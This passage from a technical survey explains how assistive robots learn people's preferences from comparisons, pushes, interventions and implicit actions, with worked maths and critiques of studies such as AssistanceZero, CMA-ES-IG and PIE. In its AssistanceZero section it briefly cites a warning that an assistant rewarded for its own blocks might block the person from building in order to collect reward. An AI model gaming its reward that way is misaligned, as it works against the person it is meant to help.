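The robot can solve this problem by assuming that she chooses with its response in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do better to put the block on top, which would leave the robot in no doubt. A block at the side therefore suggests that she wants the wide shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 100%. She loses nothing by signalling, because both placements were equally good for building the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal can be signalled unambiguously and without loss in this way, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint play. Computing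 it is as efficient as planning with a known goal.

They checked the result by computing beliefs in the block game, without human participants, and real people may not signal as reliably. The robot starts with a 25% belief that the person wants the wide shape. For a block at the side to raise that belief above 50%, people who want the wide shape must be more than three times as likely to put it there as people who want the tall shape. If a third of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side without thinking, even perfect signalling by everyone else only brings the belief to 50%. A robot that assumes everyone signals will build the wrong shape for that third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That is true in the block game, but people would first have to discover how the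 robot interprets their placements.

### AssistanceZero: houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only small assistance games, often with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses one with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both can move around and place or break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Placing or breaking a block scores +1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away.

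The assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to learn which house the person wants from what she builds and how she reacts to the blocks it places. A settings menu would be impractical. If all the houses were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 yes-or-no questions, and answering them would be more work than building the house.

A standard trial-and-error training method did badly because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might prevent the person from building in order to collect the reward itself.

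The AssistanceZero method separates making predictions from choosing actions. A neural network estimates how likely each type of block is in each cell of the hidden blueprint and predicts the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before picking one.

Training takes far more games than volunteers would play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Simulated people trained only to maximise their reward finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real players finished 80%. Assistants trained with these simulated people helped least. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a simulation that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. It finished 75% of a house in ten minutes.

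Working alone, this simulated person placed or broke 245 blocks per house. With AssistanceZero, the person placed or broke 179, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper made almost no difference, since the person still placed or broke 241 blocks.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had, and they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

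| Condition | Average rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Alone | Not rated |
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the others.

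The study was small but fairly careful, since it varied the order and hid the assistant's identity. Its results are weaker evidence about preferences than they appear, because a blueprint is a goal, and the study did not examine how people like to reach it. Participants could also see the blueprint on the screen, so they knew exactly what they were meant to want, and they could undo a wrong block with one action. A diner, however, may have only a vague idea of how she likes the fork, and a wrong movement near her face can hurt her.

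### What theory can guarantee over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that only she can see, and she takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward. *Assistance regret* is the gap between the reward they collect and what they would have collected with the best fixed pair of policies.

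The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both partners. Over enough rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best pair would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The guaranteed average shortfall shrinks faster if the person and the robot agree beforehand on a code in which strings of the person's actions stand for robot policies. Without a code, it shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, ignoring logarithms, where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With one, it shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/2</sup>, and halving it takes four times as many.

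Both rates describe the very long run. With ten possible actions each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound without a code is about 100*T*<sup>3/4</sup>. Since no round can lose more than 1, this bound guarantees nothing until *T* passes 100 million, which is more than 2,700 years of meals at a hundred bites a day. The shared code lowers that threshold to tens of thousands of rounds at best. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so the algorithms might do much better in practice.

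The assumptions are harder to meet than the required number of rounds. The person has to follow her half of the algorithm. The assistant has to see the reward after each round, but a feeding robot cannot see how much someone enjoyed a bite. The person's preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits to learning the best way to help when her preferences do respond to the assistant.

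### People who do not yet know what they like

Assistance games also assume that the person knows what she wants, which may not be true of a new diner.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player faces several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts and has to pull them to learn which pays best. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. She then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

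A robot should interpret a person's choices differently if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose a diner tries the side approach once, dislikes it, and asks for the front approach at the next ten meals. A robot that assumes she knows her own taste and chooses correctly 80% of the time would treat each request as independent evidence. If it started with even odds, it would end up favouring the front by about a million to one. But all ten requests are based on a single trial. If one trial misleads people a third of the time, perhaps because the food is too hot, the odds are only two to one.

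In the bandit experiments, assistance improved results for most kinds of simulated learner, but a robot that ignored that the person was still learning could make results worse than having no robot. A better robot would also help her explore, for example by offering the side approach again on another day so that she can compare.

This makes the robot's problem much harder. In an ordinary assistance game, the robot keeps track of what the person might want. Here it has to keep track of what she might currently believe about what she wants, and there are far more possible beliefs than possible preferences.

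The paper's first author has since looked back on it with some disappointment. The author says hardly anyone in AI safety built on the work, mainly because assistance games never caught on there. By 2022 the usual method was to train a reward model on people's ratings and optimise an AI system against it. In that method, no person acts alongside the system, and nothing explicitly allows for people's doubts about their own preferences. The author thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory, and that narrowing the original idea to bandits removed much of what made it interesting.

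That verdict seems fair for chatbots but too harsh for robots, which do act alongside a person. AssistanceZero has also weakened the complaint about scale. The bandit paper has had at least one follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), which considers people who avoid options with variable rewards. In its setting, the robot sees which kind of reward each arm gives, so it can learn how much the person values each kind.

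But the newer work does not address the problem raised in the bandit paper, that a person may not know her own preferences before she acts. Laidlaw and colleagues showed their participants the blueprint, and both 2026 papers assume that the person already knows her preference or goal before she acts.

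## Learning from comparisons, corrections and ratings

A diner who doesn't yet know how close she likes a robot to bring the fork can often say which of two approaches she prefers after seeing both. She might also push the arm away, stop it, or rate an approach. The robot can use any of these reactions to work out which weights on its features would best explain her response.

People make mistakes when they give feedback. Someone may press the wrong button, or see no difference between two movements and pick one anyway, so the robot needs a rule for how much to learn from a single answer.

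### The noisy-rational model

Most methods use the *noisy-rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which turns the assumption that people usually choose the better option into a formula:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{reward})$$

To get the probabilities, the robot computes the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the total. With two options, A and B, this comes to

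$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

so only the difference between the two rewards matters. The number β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost never picks the worse one. Suppose a slow movement is worth 2 more to her than a fast one. She then picks the slow one 88% of the time if β = 1, but only 55% of the time if β = 0.1.

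She also makes more mistakes when two movements have similar rewards. Even with β = 1, she picks the better one only 55% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.2. This is realistic, since people often choose wrongly between similar options, and such mistakes do little harm.

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight in the reward. Many methods therefore leave β out and let the size of the weights represent how consistent the person is.

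### From a choice to a belief

Bayes' rule turns a choice into a belief about the weights *w*:

$$P(w \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(\text{choice} \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, "prefers slow" and "prefers fast", and starts with 50% on each. Whichever movement she prefers is worth 2 more to her, and β = 1. She picks the slow movement. Someone who prefers slow would do that 88% of the time, and someone who prefers fast would do it 12% of the time. The robot's belief in "prefers slow" rises to

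$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

If she picks the slow movement again, the belief rises to 98%. If she picks the fast one instead, it goes back to 50%.

With β = 0.1, the first choice raises the belief only to 55%, and she would have to pick the slow movement ten times in a row to bring it to 88%. The robot usually doesn't know her β, and a later section covers what happens when it assumes the wrong value.

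A choice can fit several explanations, as when the woman at the dishwasher took the glasses first. If the slow movement also kept the fork further from the diner's face, the robot would have to offer her a choice between a slow movement that comes close and a fast one that stays away to learn whether speed or distance matters more to her. The robot can keep many possible lists of weights and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every answer.

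Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes alternatives to the noisy-rational choice model. One adds random noise from a bell curve to each option's reward, and others from behavioural economics allow for people's biases. Bayes' rule works the same way with any of these models.

### What each signal reveals and costs

The robot can treat almost any feedback as a choice. In a comparison, the person chooses one of two movements she has seen. When she pushes the arm, she chooses the new path over the one the robot was about to take.

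| Signal | What it reveals | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two movements | Which is better, but not by how much | She has to watch both |
| Ranking of three or more | The order of all of them | She has to watch them all and remember them |
| Rating | Roughly how good one movement was | She has to use the scale consistently |
| Push on the arm | Which way to change the movement, and at what point | She needs the strength and reach to push |
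| Intervention | When the behaviour became unacceptable, and what she did instead if she took over | She has to watch the robot and be ready to act |

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives the robot at most one bit of information. A ranking of three movements has six possible orders, so it gives up to 2.6 bits. The usual model of ranking assumes that the person tries to pick the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. If the movements' rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, she picks the best one first 67% of the time and then orders the other two correctly 73% of the time, so she produces the correct ranking 49% of the time.

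To give a rating, a person has to watch only one movement. Ratings can also show that the person disliked every option, which a comparison can't. But people find it hard to put numbers on behaviour, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Bıyık describes getting more information from comparisons by letting people answer "about the same" or indicate how much better one option is. Bıyık and colleagues also combined ratings with comparisons to learn how users of a lower-body exoskeleton like to walk, a setting in which the system has to learn as much as possible from each answer.

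The effort of giving feedback depends on the person. The diner who cannot use her arms cannot push the robot, and a ranking interface that requires dragging boxes with a mouse would be little use to her. She may still be able to answer a comparison by voice or by looking at one of two pictures.

### Choosing what to compare

Each answer gives the robot so little information that it matters which movements it shows. In early work on this problem, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had the system choose its own comparisons. It used comparisons because people have trouble demonstrating some behaviours, such as the motion of an arm with many joints, and assigning them numerical rewards.

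Sadigh and colleagues' method treats every possible list of weights as a point in a space. Each answer lowers the probability of the points inconsistent with it. The system picks the comparison expected to remove the largest volume of this space, much as a good player of twenty questions tries to halve the possibilities each time. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed. In a driving simulation, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct questions this way.

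But a question helps little if the person can't answer it reliably. Later methods therefore choose questions that maximise *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's preferences. This remaining uncertainty measures how inconsistently the person would answer.

In the earlier example with β = 1, the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer slow or fast. If it shows her two movements whose rewards differ by 2, it gains 0.47 bits of information about her preference on average. If it shows her two nearly identical movements whose rewards differ by 0.2, it gains 0.007 bits. The robot can't predict her answer in either case, but in the second her answer is mostly noise.

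According to Bıyık, choosing questions by information gain was about ten times as data-efficient as the methods available at the time, including volume removal. It also gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking.

### CMA-ES-IG: questions that also show progress

Using information gain to choose which movements to show has a drawback for the person teaching the robot. The robot learns most from her choice when its current estimate scores the movements equally, so it shows her those. When the estimate is nearly right, she also finds them about equally good, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that they tend to be mediocre. By then the robot may have learned that she likes a slow handover at chest height, but it keeps showing her movements that are unremarkable in those respects, so to her it seems to have learned nothing.

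An older search method, CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), has the opposite problem. It shows movements similar to the ones she ranked highly, so the movements improve over time. But they are so alike that they are hard to rank, and her mistakes can send the search in the wrong direction.

Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches in CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. The method works in a space in which each point describes a movement by its features:

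1. The robot draws many points from a bell-shaped cloud in this space.
2. It sorts the points into as many groups as the number of movements it wants to show, and takes the centre of each group. The resulting movements are visibly different.
3. The person watches the movements and ranks them.
4. The robot updates its belief about her weights with Bayes' rule.
5. It shifts the cloud towards the movements she ranked highly and widens it in directions that seem likely to bring further improvement.
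6. It repeats these steps until she is finished.

The grouping in step 2 is a substitute for computing the information gain of every possible question, and it takes less computation. The shift in step 5 makes the movements improve from one round to the next.

Dennler and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four movements 30 times. They measured *alignment*, which is 1 when the estimated weights point in the same direction as the user's true weights and 0 when the two are unrelated. The table shows the average over the 30 rounds:

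| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain learned the weights most accurately when there were few features, but CMA-ES-IG did better when there were many. At 32 features, CMA-ES-IG computed each question in 5 milliseconds, while information gain took about 6 seconds. The movements CMA-ES-IG showed were also better on average at every number of features tested.

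Dennler and colleagues ran four more simulations, which covered landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice. They conclude that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods. Their averages for the voice task don't fit this well, since alignment was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, a difference of 0.05.

#### The handover and gesture studies

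Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and Blossom, a small tabletop robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. Each participant used all three methods with each robot, without knowing the methods' names.

In each round, participants watched three movements and dragged them into order. A handover took 9 seconds and a gesture took 5. Participants could keep one movement in a box labelled "Favorite", which the researchers added after people in a pilot study wanted to refer back to earlier movements. They could also ask to see the movement the robot currently predicted they would like best.

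Afterwards they rated from 0 to 8 how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to use. They also ranked the three methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst:

| Method | Adaptation | Ease of use | Average rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants rated CMA-ES-IG significantly more adaptive than both CMA-ES and information gain, and ranked it significantly above both. They also rated it easier to use than both, but only the difference from CMA-ES was significant.

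These results help explain why a designer might accept a little less accuracy. Participants liked information gain least, even though the robots used only four features for handovers and six for gestures, a range in which it had been at least as accurate in the first simulation. Someone who sees no progress may stop teaching after five rounds, before the robot has learned enough, and so never benefit from a method that is more accurate after 30.

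However, the study measured how people felt about teaching and did not establish which method gave them the best handover. The ratings also differed by less than one point on a nine-point scale. Dennler and colleagues pooled the two tasks because the sample was small, so the scores don't show whether the advantage holds for handovers alone. The participants were university students, and the researchers acknowledge that people with limited mobility might use different input devices and give noisier answers.

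### Pushing the arm

Comparisons interrupt the task because the person has to stop and watch, but a robot can learn from a push while it works. Traditionally, robots treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way like a spring, then returned to its original path when the person let go. If the arm was carrying a mug too high, the person had to keep holding it down.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a person's push on the robot as evidence about what she wants. It applies the noisy-rational model to the push, so the robot assumes that she is more likely to push in directions that improve the movement by her own standards. The robot also assumes that pushing takes her effort.

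When she pushes, the robot first estimates the whole path she seems to want, by bending the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ (theta) is the robot's current estimate of her weights, Φ (phi) gives the features of a path, ξ<sub>H</sub> is the path she seems to want, and ξ<sub>R</sub> is the robot's own path. The step size α (alpha) sets how much the robot learns from one push. The robot then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights. To run in real time, it keeps only its best estimate of the weights rather than a probability for every possible set of weights.

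Suppose the only feature is the mug's average height above the table, and the weight on that feature starts at 0. The robot's path averages 40 centimetres, her push implies a path averaging 25, and α is 0.02. The new weight is 0.02 × (25 − 40) = −0.3, so each centimetre of height now lowers a path's score by 0.3, and the robot carries the mug lower.

The same formula can teach the robot something she didn't mean. If pushing the mug down also moved it 5 centimetres closer to her laptop, the weight on distance from the laptop would fall by 0.1. The robot would then be more likely to carry coffee near the laptop, although she was thinking only about height. If the robot has no feature for what she cares about, it has to attribute the push to the features it does have. A later section covers this problem.

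Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. The robot started each task with the wrong weights. In one condition it learned from participants' pushes, and in the other it gave way to them and then returned to its path. In all three tasks, participants put significantly less total effort and less time into pushing when the robot learned. Each movement lasted 15 seconds, so the robot had to learn quickly.

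The researchers had chosen the correct behaviour and shown it to the participants, who were told to bring it about with as little pushing as possible. This gave the researchers a known target to measure the result against, since a person's true weights can't be observed directly. But people with a clear target probably push more consistently than a woman in her own kitchen who just feels that the mug is too high. A later journal article on the approach, *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), describes pushes as often intentional, which allows that she may sometimes bump the arm by accident.

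### Turning interventions into comparisons

Sometimes a person stops the robot or takes control of it. Earlier methods often gave the robot the same penalty for every intervention. Bıyık points out that this discards information about how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. Recent methods turn each intervention into comparisons between what the robot was going to do and what the person did instead.

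#### Stretching one correction over the next moments

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) get several comparisons from one intervention. They tested their method mainly in a driving simulator. A row of dots on the screen shows where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing. When the dots show that the car will crash, the human expert takes over with a gamepad.

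The system then records that the expert's steering was better than the car's, both at the car's present position and at the next four positions on the predicted path, which the car never reaches. The car therefore learns how to act in dangerous places without going there.

After 10,000 training steps, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its drives in a test environment not used in training. The expert had controlled it for 2,900 of those steps. The best competing method reached 46% and needed the expert for 4,900 steps. The expert alone succeeded 95% of the time.

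Performance improved when the system applied each correction to four predicted positions instead of two, but increasing the number further eventually made it worse, because a sharp left turn that is correct now may be wrong half a second later. The comparisons couldn't replace ordinary imitation. In tests with a simulated expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for comparisons alone.

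#### Intervening before the mistake

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real robot arms. The method, PHIL, starts with a policy learned from a few demonstrations. An operator wearing a headset sees the next 1.5 seconds of the arm's planned movement drawn in the room, and takes over when the plan looks wrong.

While the operator is in control, the policy keeps producing plans that the robot doesn't carry out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with what the arm did over the same 1.5 seconds, starting from the same position. It then trains the policy to favour the arm's movement over the plan.

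The robot learned to pick up a banana, fold a towel, put a carrot in a pot and put a lemon in a drawer. With five correction sessions per condition, PHIL raised average success to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, an established method that only imitates the operator's corrections. With a larger, pretrained model on three of the tasks, PHIL reached 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%.

These comparisons changed two things at once, because PHIL used early corrections and HG-DAgger used corrections from operators who had no preview and often stepped in after an error. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the combinations separately, with the smallest number of demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

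| Training method | Corrections without preview | Early corrections | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Comparisons (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Comparisons helped only when the operator had intervened early. When early and late interventions were mixed, PHIL succeeded in only 12% of attempts, while plain imitation reached 52%, close to PHIL's best result of 54%. Each average comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain the gap between 52% and 54%, but not the fall to 12%. This is worrying for home use, because people would notice some mistakes early and others late.

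In both studies, people intervened to prevent failures such as a crash or a dropped carrot. The resulting comparisons are "preferences" in the technical sense, but they mostly teach the robot to reach the goal. Neither study tested whether the same training could teach a robot how a particular person likes her towels folded.

#### What the timing reveals

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) looks at both sides of an intervention, using 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and put down objects and could step in at any time.

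A person's correction provides two sets of comparisons. The first comes from how she corrects the robot, since each moment of the corrected movement should be better than the matching moment of the robot's plan. The second comes from when she steps in. If she let the robot carry on for four seconds and then stopped it, she presumably thought its behaviour was getting worse, so each moment before the intervention should be better than the next. Wang also tried assuming that the behaviour first improves and then declines, but the simpler assumption of steady decline worked better.

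Wang then tested whether the learned scores could identify where the person wanted the object to go. The error measure is 0 when the robot's probabilities match the target exactly. With a small neural network, comparing the correction with the plan moment by moment gave an error of 0.07, treating the whole correction as a single comparison gave 0.70, and using the timing alone gave 0.16. With a weighted sum of features instead, the error was at least 1.57, which suggests that this simple reward formula can be a poor fit for how people judge a movement in progress.

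Timing was more useful for predicting when someone would step in. In the tuning runs, predictions based on timing were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for predictions based on moment-by-moment comparisons of the correction and the plan. A system that combined both sources was among the best at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single source at either.

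The combined system worked about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. A manufacturer could therefore sell the robot with some ability to predict when people will object. But the result also suggests that the system had learned what people have in common, whereas learning an individual's preferences means learning how that person differs from others. The test also concerned a goal, namely where the object should go. Wang did not use the learned scores to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce how often a person has to correct it.

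### Combining several signals

A person teaching a robot would naturally use more than one kind of feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey describe someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. She first guides the arm through the whole task to give it the outline, then pushes it when the angle is wrong, and later ranks its attempts to show which went well.

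*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines demonstrations with comparisons, because good demonstrations are hard to get from people and robots learn slowly from comparisons alone.

If the robot knows the relevant features, Bayes' rule makes combining signals simple, because it can multiply the evidence from each one:

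$$P(\theta \mid D, C, Q) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(C \mid \theta)\,P(Q \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

*D* stands for the demonstrations, *C* for the corrections and *Q* for the rankings. In the earlier example, one choice of the slow movement made "prefers slow" 7.4 times as likely as "prefers fast". Suppose she also holds the robot's arm back, and people who prefer slow movements are three times as likely to do that as people who prefer fast ones. The odds that she prefers slow movements rise to about 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

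Multiplying in this way assumes that the signals are independent once her preferences are known. If she holds the arm back because it startled her and then gives it a low rating for the same reason, the robot treats one event as two independent pieces of evidence.

Mehta and Losey's method doesn't need a list of features. It trains neural networks to score a person's movement above slightly altered versions of it, so even a demonstration becomes a set of comparisons. This lets the robot learn tasks its designers didn't foresee, but the method has to assume that the altered versions are worse. If the person guides the arm along a wobbly path because the arm is heavy, a smoother version might be what they wanted.

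## Learning from what the person does during the task

Comparisons and ratings interrupt the task, and pushing the robot to correct it requires a free hand. A cook with sauce on her fingers will often put up with a badly placed bowl, so the robot gets no correction to learn from. But the way she works is also evidence of what she likes.

*Explicit feedback* is a signal that a person gives to teach or correct the robot. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that carries information about her preferences but that she did not mean as teaching, such as the order in which she picks up the toppings.

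### How much feedback busy people give

Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, counted how often 71 people gave a robot explicit feedback while they were busy playing a version of the video game Space Invaders with it. The player controlled one spaceship, and the robot, a small humanoid on the table, controlled another. The experimenter asked the players to train the robot to be a good teammate by pressing one key for "good job" and another for "bad job". The median was about 4 presses a minute and the mean was 8, with a range from 0 to 160.

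In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon says players gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. That is plausible, but the study had no group that watched the robot without playing, so it can't show how much playing reduced feedback. Players did give some feedback, since four presses a minute comes to six or seven in a 96-second game.

The robot could get more feedback by asking for it. Players who heard a reminder just before the robot tried something new pressed a key at a rate of 22 times a minute over the next ten seconds, compared with 12 for players who heard it afterwards. But across both groups, the rate after a reminder fell from 20 in the first game with a reminder to 14 in the second, so a robot that asked at every meal would probably soon get little response.

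### Faces, eyes and hands

Facial expressions can serve as implicit feedback. Candon also recorded people through their webcams while they played a game online with a software partner, and analysed 194 of them. She told AIhub that facial reactions, gaze and head position predicted fairly well which of two partner behaviours a player preferred. But strong reactions often had nothing to do with the partner. One woman looked confused and upset because an alien had just hit her ship, but a system that used only her face would have attributed her reaction to the partner.

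Actions during the task are easier to interpret. If the robot hands someone the olives and she sets them aside, they were probably the wrong thing to hand her at that moment.

*Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) makes a broader case for learning during the task. People's choices about an imagined situation may not match what they want once they are in it, and asking for those choices burdens them. Newman's dataset, HARMONIC, records people working with a robot arm on a simple object-rearranging task. It combines video, eye movements, muscle activity and the movements of the joystick that controls the arm.

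Newman sorts the combined eye and joystick movements into five patterns. In "exploration", for example, the person's eyes move a lot but the joystick hardly moves. In "correction", the person glances back and forth between parts of the scene as the robot moves. These patterns are probably better evidence of what someone is trying to do at that moment than of how they like it done.

### One set of preferences for two workers

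When a cook adds cheese to the dough, she does something the robot never does, because its job is to fetch the bowls. To learn from her action, the robot needs a link between what she does and what she wants it to do. Candon and colleagues supply the link by assuming that the same preference weights drive both:

$$R_H = R_H^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_H, \qquad R_R = R_R^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_R$$

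*R*<sub>H</sub> scores the person's actions and *R*<sub>R</sub> scores the robot's. Each has its own goal reward and features φ, but both use the same weights *w*. If she has a high weight on cheese before sauce, she adds the cheese first and also wants the robot to bring it first.

This works well for the order of toppings and the number of bowls on the counter, which affect the shared result whether the person or the robot is responsible for them. It fails when a person wants the robot to behave differently from how they do. Suppose a man with arthritis spreads the sauce slowly because his hands hurt, but wants the robot to be quick so he doesn't have to wait. If speed is one of the features, the robot will take each of his slow movements as evidence that he prefers slowness, and will slow down too.

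If a person moves slowly but wants the robot to move fast, pressing a "bad" button may not help him much, because he makes many movements for every press. Suppose each slow movement makes "likes slow" twice as likely compared with "likes fast", and each press makes "likes fast" ten times as likely compared with "likes slow". Four slow movements then outweigh one press. The designer could use separate weights for the person's speed and the robot's, but then the robot would learn nothing from the person's speed about how fast it should move.

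The division of work causes a similar problem. Candon told AIhub that she loves to cook and would want a robot mainly to do the dishes, whereas someone who hates cooking might want it to make the whole meal. Her enthusiasm while cooking is evidence that the robot should leave that task to her. Candon and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the roles in advance.

### How PIE turns actions into weights

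Their method is called PIE, for Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot observes the state, acts, and notes what the person does.
2. It stores her action as accepted, and every other action she could have taken in that state as rejected.
3. If she presses the "good" button, it stores its own action as accepted and its alternatives as rejected. If she presses "bad", it stores its own action as rejected and the alternatives as accepted.
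4. It looks for the weights that best explain everything it has stored.

For the last step, PIE applies the noisy-rational model to these sets of actions. The likelihood of a list of weights is a product with one factor for each piece of feedback:

$$L(w) = \prod \frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{accepted}} B(s,a)}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{accepted or rejected}} B(s,a)}, \qquad B(s,a) = e^{\hat\beta\,R(s,a)}$$

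For implicit feedback, *R* is the score of her action, and for a button press, it is the score of the robot's action. $\hat\beta$ is how consistently the robot assumes she acts or presses the button, and its value can differ between the two kinds of feedback.

Suppose sauce and cheese are both in front of her, either would bring the pizza equally close to completion, and she takes the cheese. If $\hat\beta$ and γ are both 1, the probability of that choice is 88% with a weight of 2 on "cheese before sauce", 50% with a weight of 0, and 12% with a weight of −2. The robot therefore raises its estimate of the weight, which also makes fetching the cheese first look better.

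As in the dishwasher example, the robot learns nothing from her action if it has left her no choice. She can also return an ingredient, and the robot learns from that too.

"Good" gives the robot more information than "bad". If there are six possible actions and the robot knows nothing about the person's weights, "good" identifies the best action and provides 2.6 bits, while "bad" rules out one action and provides about 0.3. These figures assume that the person presses "good" only when no other action would have been better. But in the Space Invaders study, 83% of players said they gave feedback when the robot was trying to help. PIE would treat praise for effort as meaning that the robot had made the best move.

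The robot starts with random guesses at the full list of weights. After each piece of feedback, it adjusts every guess from its current value in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. It uses the average of the guesses as its estimate. If no feedback is relevant to a weight, the guesses for that weight stay scattered.

PIE accounts only for the immediate reward of each action. That is reasonable for adding a topping, but the robot would misread a cook who clears a space now because she will need it in five minutes.

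### The simulated cooks

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured error as the distance between the robot's average estimate and the eight true weights, so 0 would be a perfect estimate. After ten pizzas, the error was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, significantly lower than with explicit feedback alone (0.25) or implicit feedback alone (0.24).

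The simulated cook was an ideal teacher. It pressed a button after every robot action and pressed "good" exactly when no other action would have scored higher. It also chose its own actions using the same noisy-rational formula that the robot used to interpret them.

Combined feedback gave the robot twice as many observations as either kind alone, so the simulation doesn't show whether combining the two kinds helped or just having more observations. This hardly matters in a household, because the person's actions take no extra effort.

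### When the robot misjudges how consistent people are

The robot rarely knows how consistently a person follows her preferences. To test the effect of a wrong assumption, Candon and colleagues simulated cooks whose true consistency, β, was 1 or 10, and gave the robot either the correct value or the other one. Using the wrong β for the cook's actions significantly increased the final error, and the increase was clearest when the cook was less consistent than the robot assumed.

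A robot can misjudge how much a person cares about a preference if it assumes the wrong β, which measures how consistently she picks the option she values more. Suppose a cook picks her favourite of two bowls 88% of the time. If her β is 1, the favourite is worth 2 more to her than the other bowl. A robot that assumes a β of 10 infers a difference of only 0.2, a tenth of the true value. It will then sacrifice her preference for a small gain in progress on the task.

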